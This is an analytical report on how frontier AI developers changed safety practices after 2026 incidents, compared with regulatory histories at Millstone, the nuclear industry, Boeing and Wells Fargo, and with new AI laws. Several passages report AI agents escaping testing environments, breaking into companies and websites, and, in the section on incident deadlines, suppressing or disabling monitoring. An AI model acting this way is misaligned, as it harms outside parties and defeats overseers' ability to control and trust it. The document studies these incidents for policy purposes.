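The September breach can just as easily be seen as evidence against OpenAI. On 18 August, a month earlier, the company had said it was using stricter network isolation and continuous security testing. A model still got onto the internet through a configuration error, the kind of mistake that careful routine checks are supposed to catch. So OpenAI had become better at noticing breaches but could not yet reliably prevent them.

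Public information also doesn't show whether breaches became rarer, because better monitors find incidents that older ones would have missed. In some cases, nobody has confirmed whose agents were responsible. The research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics were like those Transluce had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents, far more than the company has described in detail.

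Disclosure improved unevenly across the industry. Anthropic disclosed its breaches 9 days after OpenAI's announcement and Meta disclosed one after 15 days, so news of one company's accident seems to have made others quicker to look for their own or to admit them. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. This was 59 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the Hugging Face attack had been major news for two months. Google may have made internal changes, but it was not yet in the habit of disclosing incidents promptly.

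Companies also delivered somewhat less outside scrutiny than they had promised. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog cited earlier, finds that the developers are doing good things but not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's own description supports him. The company says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. That may be sensible, but employees can also notice things that nobody asked them to evaluate, which assessors with limited access may miss.

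METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. But the faster pace would also give safety staff more new capabilities to deal with each month that training goes ahead.

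Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Safety-climate surveys from before July and from November would help show whether the culture changed, but neither company appears to have published one. Observers have to rely on judgements such as Mowshowitz's (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

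None of the steps in the two tables can yet count as a norm. Several required real sacrifices, which meets half the test for one. But reporters, officials, outside evaluators and competitors were all watching from late July onwards, so we can't tell from the autumn what these companies would do unobserved. Their response does show that behaviour can change within one release cycle when enough people are paying attention.

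### Why the causes are hard to separate

The events of 2026 can't show whether the accident caused these changes or whether employees, investigators or investors did, because the pressures arrived within a few months of one another and most pushed in the same direction. Knowing the cause would be useful because a government or a board could then try to reproduce it without the accident.

Even OpenAI's first pause, the fastest response to the attack on Hugging Face, may have been partly due to a rule from the year before. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be at that level. OpenAI might therefore have had to stop work on Astra in August even if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face. This would be encouraging, because it would mean that a rule managers adopt when they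 are under little pressure can still restrain them when they are in a hurry.

The evaluator agreements have at least three possible causes. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise in September, its own employees were asking it to keep that promise, and it had signed a White House accord that called for independent assessments. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. But in the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, which leaves room for other motives.

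Anthropic's share sale also makes the motive for its pretraining delay harder to judge. The prospectus that mentioned the delay is dated 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November. A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible and avoid a scandal, but it also wants investors to believe it will keep up with OpenAI. Listing the delay as a risk would protect Anthropic from complaints by investors, whatever the original motive for the delay.

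It's also hard to learn much from the market's reaction. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI. Investors may have liked the caution or thought six weeks made no difference. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, but the accident may still have contributed to it indirectly. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and Hugging Face had been attacked. He concluded that "We must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. An accident at a competitor may therefore have changed his view of the risk, and that view may have led to the delay even though no incident at Anthropic prompted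 it.

The companies also influenced one another. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Either way, the responses of OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic revealed its training pause about two weeks after OpenAI revealed its own, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators only after Anthropic had.

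Seeing a company pause during one such autumn does not reveal which pressures mattered. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the accident, staff pressure, investigations and a share sale each had an independent 50% chance of making a company pause. With all four, the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. Without the investigations, it is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. Removing one pressure lowers the chance by only about six percentage points, even though any one alone would raise it from zero to 50%. The same arithmetic suggests that a company's caution could survive the loss of one pressure and then decline quickly as the others fade.

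The dates rule out some explanations. Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February, so the July attack can't have been the reason. OpenAI introduced Control Room a week before California's lawsuit of 16 November, so the lawsuit can't have prompted it. The lawsuit may have affected how OpenAI presented its safeguards on 18 November, but so may the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Google's models broke into three companies two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Google made no public response until a newspaper asked. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack on it, and OpenAI announced its first pause within three weeks of admitting responsibility. This suggests that exposure does more than the accident itself to make companies act. But the comparison covers only two companies, and Google may have tightened its controls in May without saying so.

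Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay should be more informative than anything it did in November. The share sale is over, so an extension could not be attributed to an approaching sale. Anthropic would also risk falling behind its main competitor, OpenAI, which may release its next leading model soon after the decision.

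## How long regulators in other industries took to change a company's safety culture

Regulators usually tell companies to fix equipment or follow procedures, and less often to change how their staff treat danger or colleagues who warn of it. Four American cases come close enough to compare: a nuclear power station, the nuclear industry as a whole, an aircraft manufacturer and a bank. The quickest of the three companies took about 20 months to satisfy its regulator for the first time, nearly eight times OpenAI's recent average of 78 days between releases.

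### Millstone nuclear power station

Workers at Millstone, a three-reactor station in Waterford, Connecticut, spent years taking safety problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, because managers tended to ignore or punish workers who raised them. The owner, Northeast Utilities, knew this. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that in August 1991 one of the company's task groups blamed a lack of trust and respect between employees and managers, and that studies in 1995 and 1996 found much the same. The NRC also cited the company for violations, but this had little effect.

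By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were out of service, one for refuelling and two because of equipment faults. In June the NRC ruled that none could restart without its commissioners' approval. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (24 October 1996) then required the company, as a condition of restarting, to carry out a plan that would let employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The company also had to hire an independent firm to oversee the plan until the NRC was satisfied.

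The shutdown cost the owner millions of dollars a day in repairs and replacement electricity, and by 1997 its share price had fallen from $26 to under $8, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*. The article's first author sat on a team that advised the owner's board, so he was well informed but not neutral. In September 1996, a month before the order, the company hired Bruce Kenyon to run its nuclear business. He asked the vice presidents and directors to grade one another from A to D. In his third week he fired two of the three vice presidents and demoted the third. About 40 managers eventually lost their posts.

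Appointing the overseer took much longer. The NRC conditionally approved Little Harbor Consultants 165 days after the order and took another 98 days to approve the firm's plan of work. The total of 263 days is more than three release cycles. But Little Harbor had begun reviewing the company's programmes in May 1997, before the NRC approved the plan.

Little Harbor listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and graded each on a five-step scale from red to green. Any grade below the middle one ruled out a restart. Little Harbor interviewed 239 workers in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group, and asked whether they would raise a concern and whether they trusted the company to deal with it. It also watched meetings, read complaint files and investigated disputes. In April 1998 it found the company's performance acceptable, and on 29 June the NRC allowed the first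 reactor to restart, 613 days after the order.

Some opinions changed sooner. In the company's own surveys, workers rated their leaders on a scale from 1 to 8. The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997, but only to 5.80 by November 1997. Most of the gain came before the NRC had approved Little Harbor's plan, which suggests that the new managers contributed more to it than the overseer did.

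Complaints didn't fall in the same period. The NRC received 71 allegations about Millstone in 1996 and 74 in 1997, the most for any American nuclear site that year, while concerns raised with the company rose from 96 to 199. Callan thought the increase in internal concerns showed that employees had become more willing to go to their managers. That is plausible, and allegations to the NRC fell substantially in late 1998.

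The hardest test came in the summer of 1997, about nine months after the order. Two contractors raised safety concerns about work on an important project, and their managers fired them with the approval of several layers of Millstone's management. Kenyon supported the firings at first, but Ed Morgan, who ran the company's employee concerns programme, persuaded him to reverse them.

Mike Brothers, the vice president responsible for making it safe to speak up, admitted that he had been "going through the motions" until then. He had not believed that anyone at Millstone would harass a person for raising a safety concern until he heard the evidence about the two contractors. The company then created a board of senior managers to review proposed discipline for signs of retaliation before it took effect.

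Little Harbor's oversight ended in March 1999. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, had recommended ending it after seven months of good performance with little help from the overseer, though he warned of "still some fragility" in the company's programmes. When Little Harbor returned as a consultant that summer, it found some areas had improved, others had slipped, and managers wanted to return to normal too soon. Some managers complained of a "reverse chilling effect" that made them afraid to discipline anyone.

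By August 2000, Northeast Utilities had sold the Millstone station, or at least agreed to sell it, for $1.3 billion. Two decades later, an executive at its owner, Dominion, told The Day (2021) that employees there were not afraid to raise safety issues. This is the company's own account, and Millstone's managers might well have said the same in the early 1990s.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

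The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led industry leaders to form the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without an order from a regulator. They did so in less than six months, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). INPO inspects plants, supports training, analyses operating problems and helps struggling plants.

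INPO's main sanction is embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed annual session where INPO shows the chief executives of nuclear companies a ranking of plants from best to worst. Those with plants near the bottom have to sit among peers who know how hard it is to run a plant well.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees treats the system as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to industry leaders' belief that a disaster at one plant would damage them all. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, gives a more financial explanation, which is that plant owners in effect insured one another under American liability law, and a plant outside INPO would have found it almost impossible to get insurance. If so, owners had little choice but to join, even though membership was formally voluntary.

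Others give outsiders more of the credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the nuclear industry had to tougher regulation after the accident and to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify the faults of particular plants. INPO and the NRC were both pressing for change in the 1980s, so we can't tell from the industry's improvement how much either would have achieved alone.

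Changes in the plants are much harder to date than INPO's founding. Rees published his account in 1994, so the transformation he describes took less than 16 years, and much of it must have happened earlier in that period. Nuclear Newswire's *Insights from the Three Mile Island accident* describes improvements that continued for 40 years.

Millstone also shows the limits of INPO's approach. INPO sent inspectors to every American plant, yet Millstone's managers discouraged dissent for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse in Ohio as another plant with severe safety problems where workers were afraid to speak. Experienced operators may be better at spotting poor operation than fear, and a ranking that only executives see does not protect frightened employees.

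### Boeing after the door-plug failure

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month so that Boeing would put safety and quality ahead of speed. Boeing replaced its senior leaders. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, about 21 months after the accident, and approved a rise to 47 in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

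FAA inspectors judged Boeing's progress themselves, mainly by the quality of its production. One test involved airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a new aircraft is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA returned the job to Boeing on 20 July 2026, after eight months of data showed comparable findings in both sets of weeks (FAA, 2026).

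Comparing a company's own judgement with an outsider's on the same production lines is a better test than checking whether the company has an inspection procedure. But Boeing's inspectors knew the comparison was under way. It also measured the quality of aircraft, which gives little indication of whether a mechanic would stop the line when a delivery was late.

The FAA has since relaxed its restrictions on Boeing without declaring that the company's safety culture has changed. It certified the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026 and approved production of the MAX 10 in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). But the FAA (2026) said in August that its inspectors would stay in Boeing's factories and continue to assess the company's safety culture.

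The caution is justified. After the crashes of 2018 and 2019, authorities grounded the 737 MAX for nearly two years, a much harsher measure than a production limit. Whatever Boeing changed during the grounding did not prevent the door-plug failure, another serious failure in production.

Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said that its Renton factory can't build 57 aircraft a month, as the company once hoped, with its current safety and quality processes. Boeing is adding a production line elsewhere instead. It is mildly encouraging that he told investors safety limited how fast one factory could build, but it would be more encouraging if Boeing had no other way to raise output.

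### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Wells Fargo's regulator faced a similar problem, though the harm was financial rather than physical. Employees under pressure from sales quotas had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, the order was unprecedented and led to the removal of four directors.

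After outside reviewers examined the improvements and the Federal Reserve made its own assessment, the Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) said the work had "spanned nearly a decade".

The asset cap hurt Wells Fargo, but it left the bank with enough income to change slowly. American Banker's figures imply a profit of about $20 billion in 2024, while the cap was still in place. Northeast Utilities, by contrast, was facing bankruptcy within about a year of shutting its reactors.

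Even so, the cap may have made the bank change faster than it otherwise would have. Two 2011 orders about its mortgage business did not limit its growth, and they ended only in February 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Those orders concerned different problems, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Politics may also have affected when the orders ended. Regulators ended seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo in less than five months of 2025, soon after Donald Trump's second term began, and a new administration can change a regulator's standards faster than a bank can change its habits. In September 2024, more than six years into the Federal Reserve's order, another regulator had found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering. But Michael Barr, who had led the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks until February 2025, also endorsed lifting the cap, though he thought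 the bank had more to do.

### The durations compared

The table converts each duration into 78-day release cycles. If only the month of a start or end date is known, the calculation uses the middle of that month.

| Case and milestone | From | To | Days | Release cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millstone: first reactor allowed to restart | Order, 24 October 1996 | 29 June 1998 | 613 | 8 |
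| Millstone: outside oversight ended | Order, 24 October 1996 | March 1999 | About 870 | 11 |
| Nuclear industry: INPO founded | Accident, March 1979 | Within six months | Under 184 | Under 2.4 |
| Nuclear industry: Rees published his account of the change | Accident, March 1979 | 1994 | At most 5,760 | At most 74 |
| Boeing: production limit first raised | Accident, January 2024 | October 2025 | About 640 | 8 |
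| Boeing: full power to certify new 737 MAXs returned | Power withdrawn, 2019 | 20 July 2026 | 2,390 to 2,760 | 31 to 35 |
| Wells Fargo: asset cap lifted | Order, February 2018 | 3 June 2025 | About 2,670 | 34 |
| Wells Fargo: whole order ended | Order, February 2018 | 5 March 2026 | About 2,940 | 38 |

Only INPO's founding took close to one release cycle, and creating an organisation is more like introducing a new rule than a new norm. Boeing and Millstone both took eight cycles, but the two figures are not really comparable. After eight cycles, Millstone had satisfied an overseer who interviewed hundreds of workers about their willingness to speak up, whereas Boeing had shown that it could build 42 aircraft a month to an acceptable standard.

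Millstone had several advantages over Wells Fargo. It earned nothing while its reactors stood idle, it was a single site where a new leader could gather all the employees on the lawn, and an independent firm reported the remaining problems at regular public meetings. Each would plausibly speed up change, but one fast case can't show which mattered most. Boeing moved fairly quickly towards its first milestone without a complete stop in production or an independent overseer, though it had to demonstrate less than Millstone did.

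The dates also reflect how regulators work. The NRC stated in its order that it would review Millstone's performance 12 to 24 months after the company began to carry out its plan, so an early finish was unlikely. Millstone also needed physical work. Nuclear Engineering International reports more than 150 modifications connected with the first reactor's restart, which could have kept it shut for a long time even if every manager had been completely open.

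Some of the 613 days were wasted. The company did not set up a properly staffed group to improve the treatment of employees until December 1997, more than a year after the order. In January 1998 Little Harbor phoned the parent company to complain about a lack of urgency. Even a company losing millions of dollars a day can be slow to organise itself, and a better-organised one might have finished some months sooner.

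### Outside force and willing insiders

One explanation for these cases is that people inside a company often know what is wrong but have no strong reason to fix it, so an authority has to give them one. The opposing view is that outside force works only where some insiders already want change, and otherwise produces resentment and paperwork. If the first view is right, a government would increase the penalties for doing nothing, but if the second is right, it would look for reformers inside the company and strengthen their position.

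Millstone's history before the order is good evidence that outside force was needed. The company had diagnosed its problem in 1991 and its employees were complaining loudly, but their complaints and the NRC's ordinary penalties achieved little in the next five years. The pressure changed in 1996, when the owner could no longer sell electricity.

The case for crediting insiders is that they did the work. The NRC required a safety-conscious workplace but, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, gave no guidance on how to create one. Employee volunteers drafted the new system for handling concerns, and Morgan, who worked for the company, got the contractors' dismissal reversed. When the Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's cap, Barr credited the combination of "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision," according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction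 on Wells Fargo* (2025).

At all three companies, outside force seems to have worked partly by changing who was in charge, which reduces the conflict between the explanation based on outside force and the one based on willing insiders. Kenyon joined Millstone before the NRC's order on employees' concerns, but after the shutdown had made its old leaders' positions untenable. The vice president he hired then brought in Morgan, his former chief of staff in the Navy. Brothers was already there and became a reformer only when he had to deal with a real case of harassment.

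New leaders weren't enough. Marty Bowling, who led the recovery of another of Millstone's reactors, blamed the station's problems on ineffective leadership. But he told Nuclear Engineering International that the company also had to rebuild the processes its leaders had broken, such as training and fixing known faults.

None of these cases shows whether strong pressure can change a company that keeps its old leaders. This matters for AI developers because a founder who controls most of the votes can stay through a crisis that would force out an ordinary chief executive.

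### When an order produces paperwork

A company under orders has to prove it is complying, and documents are the easiest proof to produce. Millstone's plan contained more than 130 action items. The company also wrote a policy, a list of 18 attributes of a good workplace, a handbook, and flowcharts on laminated cards for managers to carry. Some of this was useful. However, in the summer of 1997, managers approved the firing of two contractors who had raised concerns. That same summer, on 7 August, the company issued a policy promising that anyone could raise concerns without retaliation.

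Numbers can mislead in the same way. In mid-1997 the company counted 33 groups at Millstone where people were reluctant to raise problems or managers failed to deal with them. By March 1998 it counted nine, but it had stopped counting new cases that it caught early and began to act on. Callan concluded that the total might no longer be a useful measure.

In May 1998, weeks before the restart at Millstone, the commissioners asked for an assessment of a document in which the station's managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics" (NRC, 1998). The managers may have meant people who obstructed the recovery, but given Millstone's history, employees could easily have read it as a threat to critics.

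Regulators can also record a safety problem as resolved before it has been fixed. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) claimed that one problem that could melt a reactor's core had reappeared four times since the NRC declared it "resolved" eleven years earlier. It also counted 389 high-priority improvements that plant operators said they had made but the NRC had yet to verify. POGO campaigns against failures in government, so it has reason to choose the worst examples, but these claims can be checked.

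The authorities in these cases found some ways to reduce the risk. Little Harbor interviewed workers and followed real disputes to the end, so a good handbook alone wasn't enough to satisfy it. The Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo grow again once the bank had improved its risk programme, but kept the rest of the order for another nine months, until the bank had shown that the programme worked and a second outside review was complete.

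An overseer may also write flattering reports if it hopes for more work from the company. To prevent this, Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended. The company later asked to drop this condition and keep the firm as a consultant, and NRC staff agreed because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical. They were probably right, but the next overseer would have reason to expect the same exception.

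### How AI developers compare

Like Millstone, a frontier AI developer employs technical specialists, some of whom have given specific warnings, and may have managers who regard those warnings as disloyal. The firing of Millstone's two contractors and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers both raised the question of whether the company was punishing misconduct or criticism. A developer could set up a board like Millstone's within one release cycle to examine such dismissals beforehand. Millstone's board had no member from outside the company, and including one would make a developer's board more convincing.

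Kenyon's first three weeks and a survey like Millstone's would also each fit into a release cycle. However, the first large improvement at Millstone took seven months to appear, or nearly three cycles.

Delaying a developer's next model wouldn't stop its revenue the way shutting down a reactor stops the revenue from that reactor, because the developer could keep selling its current model. It would be closer to the position of Wells Fargo, which could still make money but not grow. The delay would put more pressure on the developer if customers moved quickly to a competitor's newer model, and less if every competitor had to wait too.

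NRC inspectors could also check a reactor against its licence and design documents, but nobody has an equally settled description of a safe frontier model. Little Harbor's questions about whether people dare to speak up would work at an AI developer, but an overseer could not learn from the answers whether staff were worried about the right things.

INPO's peer pressure may be easier to copy than the NRC's powers. AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's sense of common fate, since the attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny to all of them. But they do not insure one another, and they compete far more directly than most American utilities did in the 1980s. Competition seems to have done harm at Millstone, where managers avoided spending they thought unnecessary because of a prediction that the station would soon have to compete on cost.

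Perhaps the largest difference between Millstone and a frontier AI developer is that Millstone's reactors stayed the same while the organisation changed. Its managers had 613 days to learn to run them more carefully. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would release seven leading models in that time, and the main danger of the seventh might not be one that staff had learned to worry about with the first.

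## What AI laws have changed so far, and how long they took

The nuclear, aviation and banking regulators in those cases already had their powers when they needed them, but lawmakers had to create new ones for frontier AI. The European Union took about 1,930 days, or 25 of OpenAI's recent 78-day release cycles, to go from proposing a law to having a regulator that could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. California took less than a year, but its law requires less.

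### From proposal to enforcement

The dates given for the EU's AI Act are for its rules on general-purpose models. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect earlier, on 2 February 2025.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties begin | Enforcement powers begin | Proposal to enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 days (24.7 cycles) |
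| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 359 days (4.6 cycles) |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 667 days (8.6 cycles) |

Negotiation took 1,126 of the EU's 1,929 days. Developers of general-purpose models then had 438 days before their duties began, and another 365 before the European Commission could enforce them. Some of the delay was useful, because the Commission's proposal, made 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiation, so a quicker law would hardly have applied to frontier developers.

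SB 53 spent 265 days in California's legislature and took effect 94 days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. It was California's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. From the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 until SB 53 took effect, the process lasted 694 days, or nearly nine release cycles. SB 53 passed partly because it was milder. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them.

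New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois had a law, SB 315, by September 2026. *United States*, Tam's legal summary of the new state rules, says the Illinois law adds yearly independent audits, but not until 2028. The first audit will therefore come at least 470 days, or six release cycles, after the law's adoption. Tam also notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would impose mandatory requirements, but none has become law.

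Lawmakers choose much of the wait after a law is adopted. California gave companies 94 days, New York gave them about 380, and the EU took 803 days to reach full enforcement. Companies need some time to prepare, but a developer that already has a safety framework doesn't need a year to publish it.

An accident speeds up the early stages. On 18 September 2026, 67 days after OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, some of them from the bill he had vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He published an expert panel's recommendations 61 days later, so California went from the accident to a list of proposals in 128 days, or 1.6 cycles.

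California's legislature returns on 7 December. If a new bill moved as fast as SB 53, it would take effect at the start of December 2027, about six and a half release cycles after the attack. The legislature can act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### What the laws require

SB 53's full duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how their internal governance makes sure that staff carry it out. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

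Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. The law now penalizes a company for breaking its framework, though it largely lets the company decide what the framework says. It also gives outsiders a document to compare with the company's conduct, as Edgar Schein recommended.

Analysts disagree about whether requiring transparency is enough. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of a consensus on requiring safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies already say their models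 may help people build biological weapons. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

The objection has some force for safety culture, because a company can publish an accurate framework and follow it exactly without anyone on its staff thinking differently about danger. But a law that prescribed detailed conduct would need revising every few releases, and none of these legislatures works that fast.

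### The EU Code's measure on risk culture

The most direct attempt to regulate safety culture is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for managing the gravest risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The Code gives seven example indicators of such a culture.

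| Indicator | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's framework to staff | Managers' behaviour |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Behaviour, and perhaps a norm |
| Staff who assess risk have suitable incentives and enough independence | Written rules |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Safety climate |
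| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Behaviour |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Written rules |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about these risks | Behaviour |

This is a good list. It covers several layers of culture, and the survey would measure safety climate roughly as Zohar's factory studies did. Under the fifth indicator, having a reporting channel would not count as evidence that anyone uses it. If the Commission asked OpenAI about the second indicator, the dismissal of three outspoken safety researchers would be an obvious place to start.

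The measure has other weaknesses. The indicators are examples, so a signatory can emphasise the easy ones, and the Code sets no minimum survey score. It also does not require companies to publish survey results, so a company could satisfy the Commission with evidence that the public never sees. A yearly survey would produce one reading for every 4.7 release cycles, too few to tell whether the climate had changed between one model and the next.

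The Commission's AI Office said it would not treat signatories as breaking their commitments if they hadn't carried out all of them in the first year. The measure has therefore carried the threat of a fine only since 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Any improvement in risk culture that a company reported that autumn could be due to the threat of a fine or to the attack.

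### Incident deadlines

Incident-reporting rules could affect habits more directly, because someone at the company has to notice a problem, decide that it must be reported, and tell the authorities by a deadline. Most of these deadlines are short compared with a release cycle.

| Rule | Deadline | Share of a 78-day cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days | 19% |
| SB 53, imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1% |
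| RAISE Act, safety incident | 72 hours | 4% |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6% |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3% |
| California panel's proposal, critical safety incident | 48 hours | 3% |

The last row comes from Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and it would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI.

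Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to two makes little difference when a company takes months to discover a breach, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A shorter deadline would matter more for a company that knew about an incident and was still debating whether to disclose it.

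The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 mostly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which Jefferson Public Radio describes as a high bar. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, so it may have fallen outside the law's reporting rule. In a September order, Newsom asked how to widen the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings, which suggests that his office did not think the law clearly covered them.

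SB 53 does have one category of incident that developers must report even if no one is injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and even disable monitoring. That seems closer to this category than the attack does. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because such reports are confidential. California is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

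### Developers' frameworks before and after

So far, the laws have most clearly affected developers' documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. This was 147 days after SB 53 took effect and 66 days before the Commission's powers did. The framework covers four main kinds of risk, the same four that the EU Code requires signatories to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

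In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would deal with the subject in other ways. Thirteen months later a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, was back in an official framework. OpenAI might have restored it anyway, but the match with the Code's list makes the law a much likelier reason. The change came about four release cycles after the EU duties began. It is a change in a written rule and doesn't show that staff now hold back a model that is too persuasive.

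OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. There are innocent reasons for having two documents, since regulators want particular headings in a particular order and engineers need something they can use.

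But the division also lets a company put its firm obligations in one document and its ambitions in another. If only the first is enforceable, the law enforces only the less demanding promises. Lawyers could reasonably advise a company to keep the enforceable document modest, and engineers would then learn that the ambitious one is optional. SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally from its voluntary policy less than two months after the law took effect.

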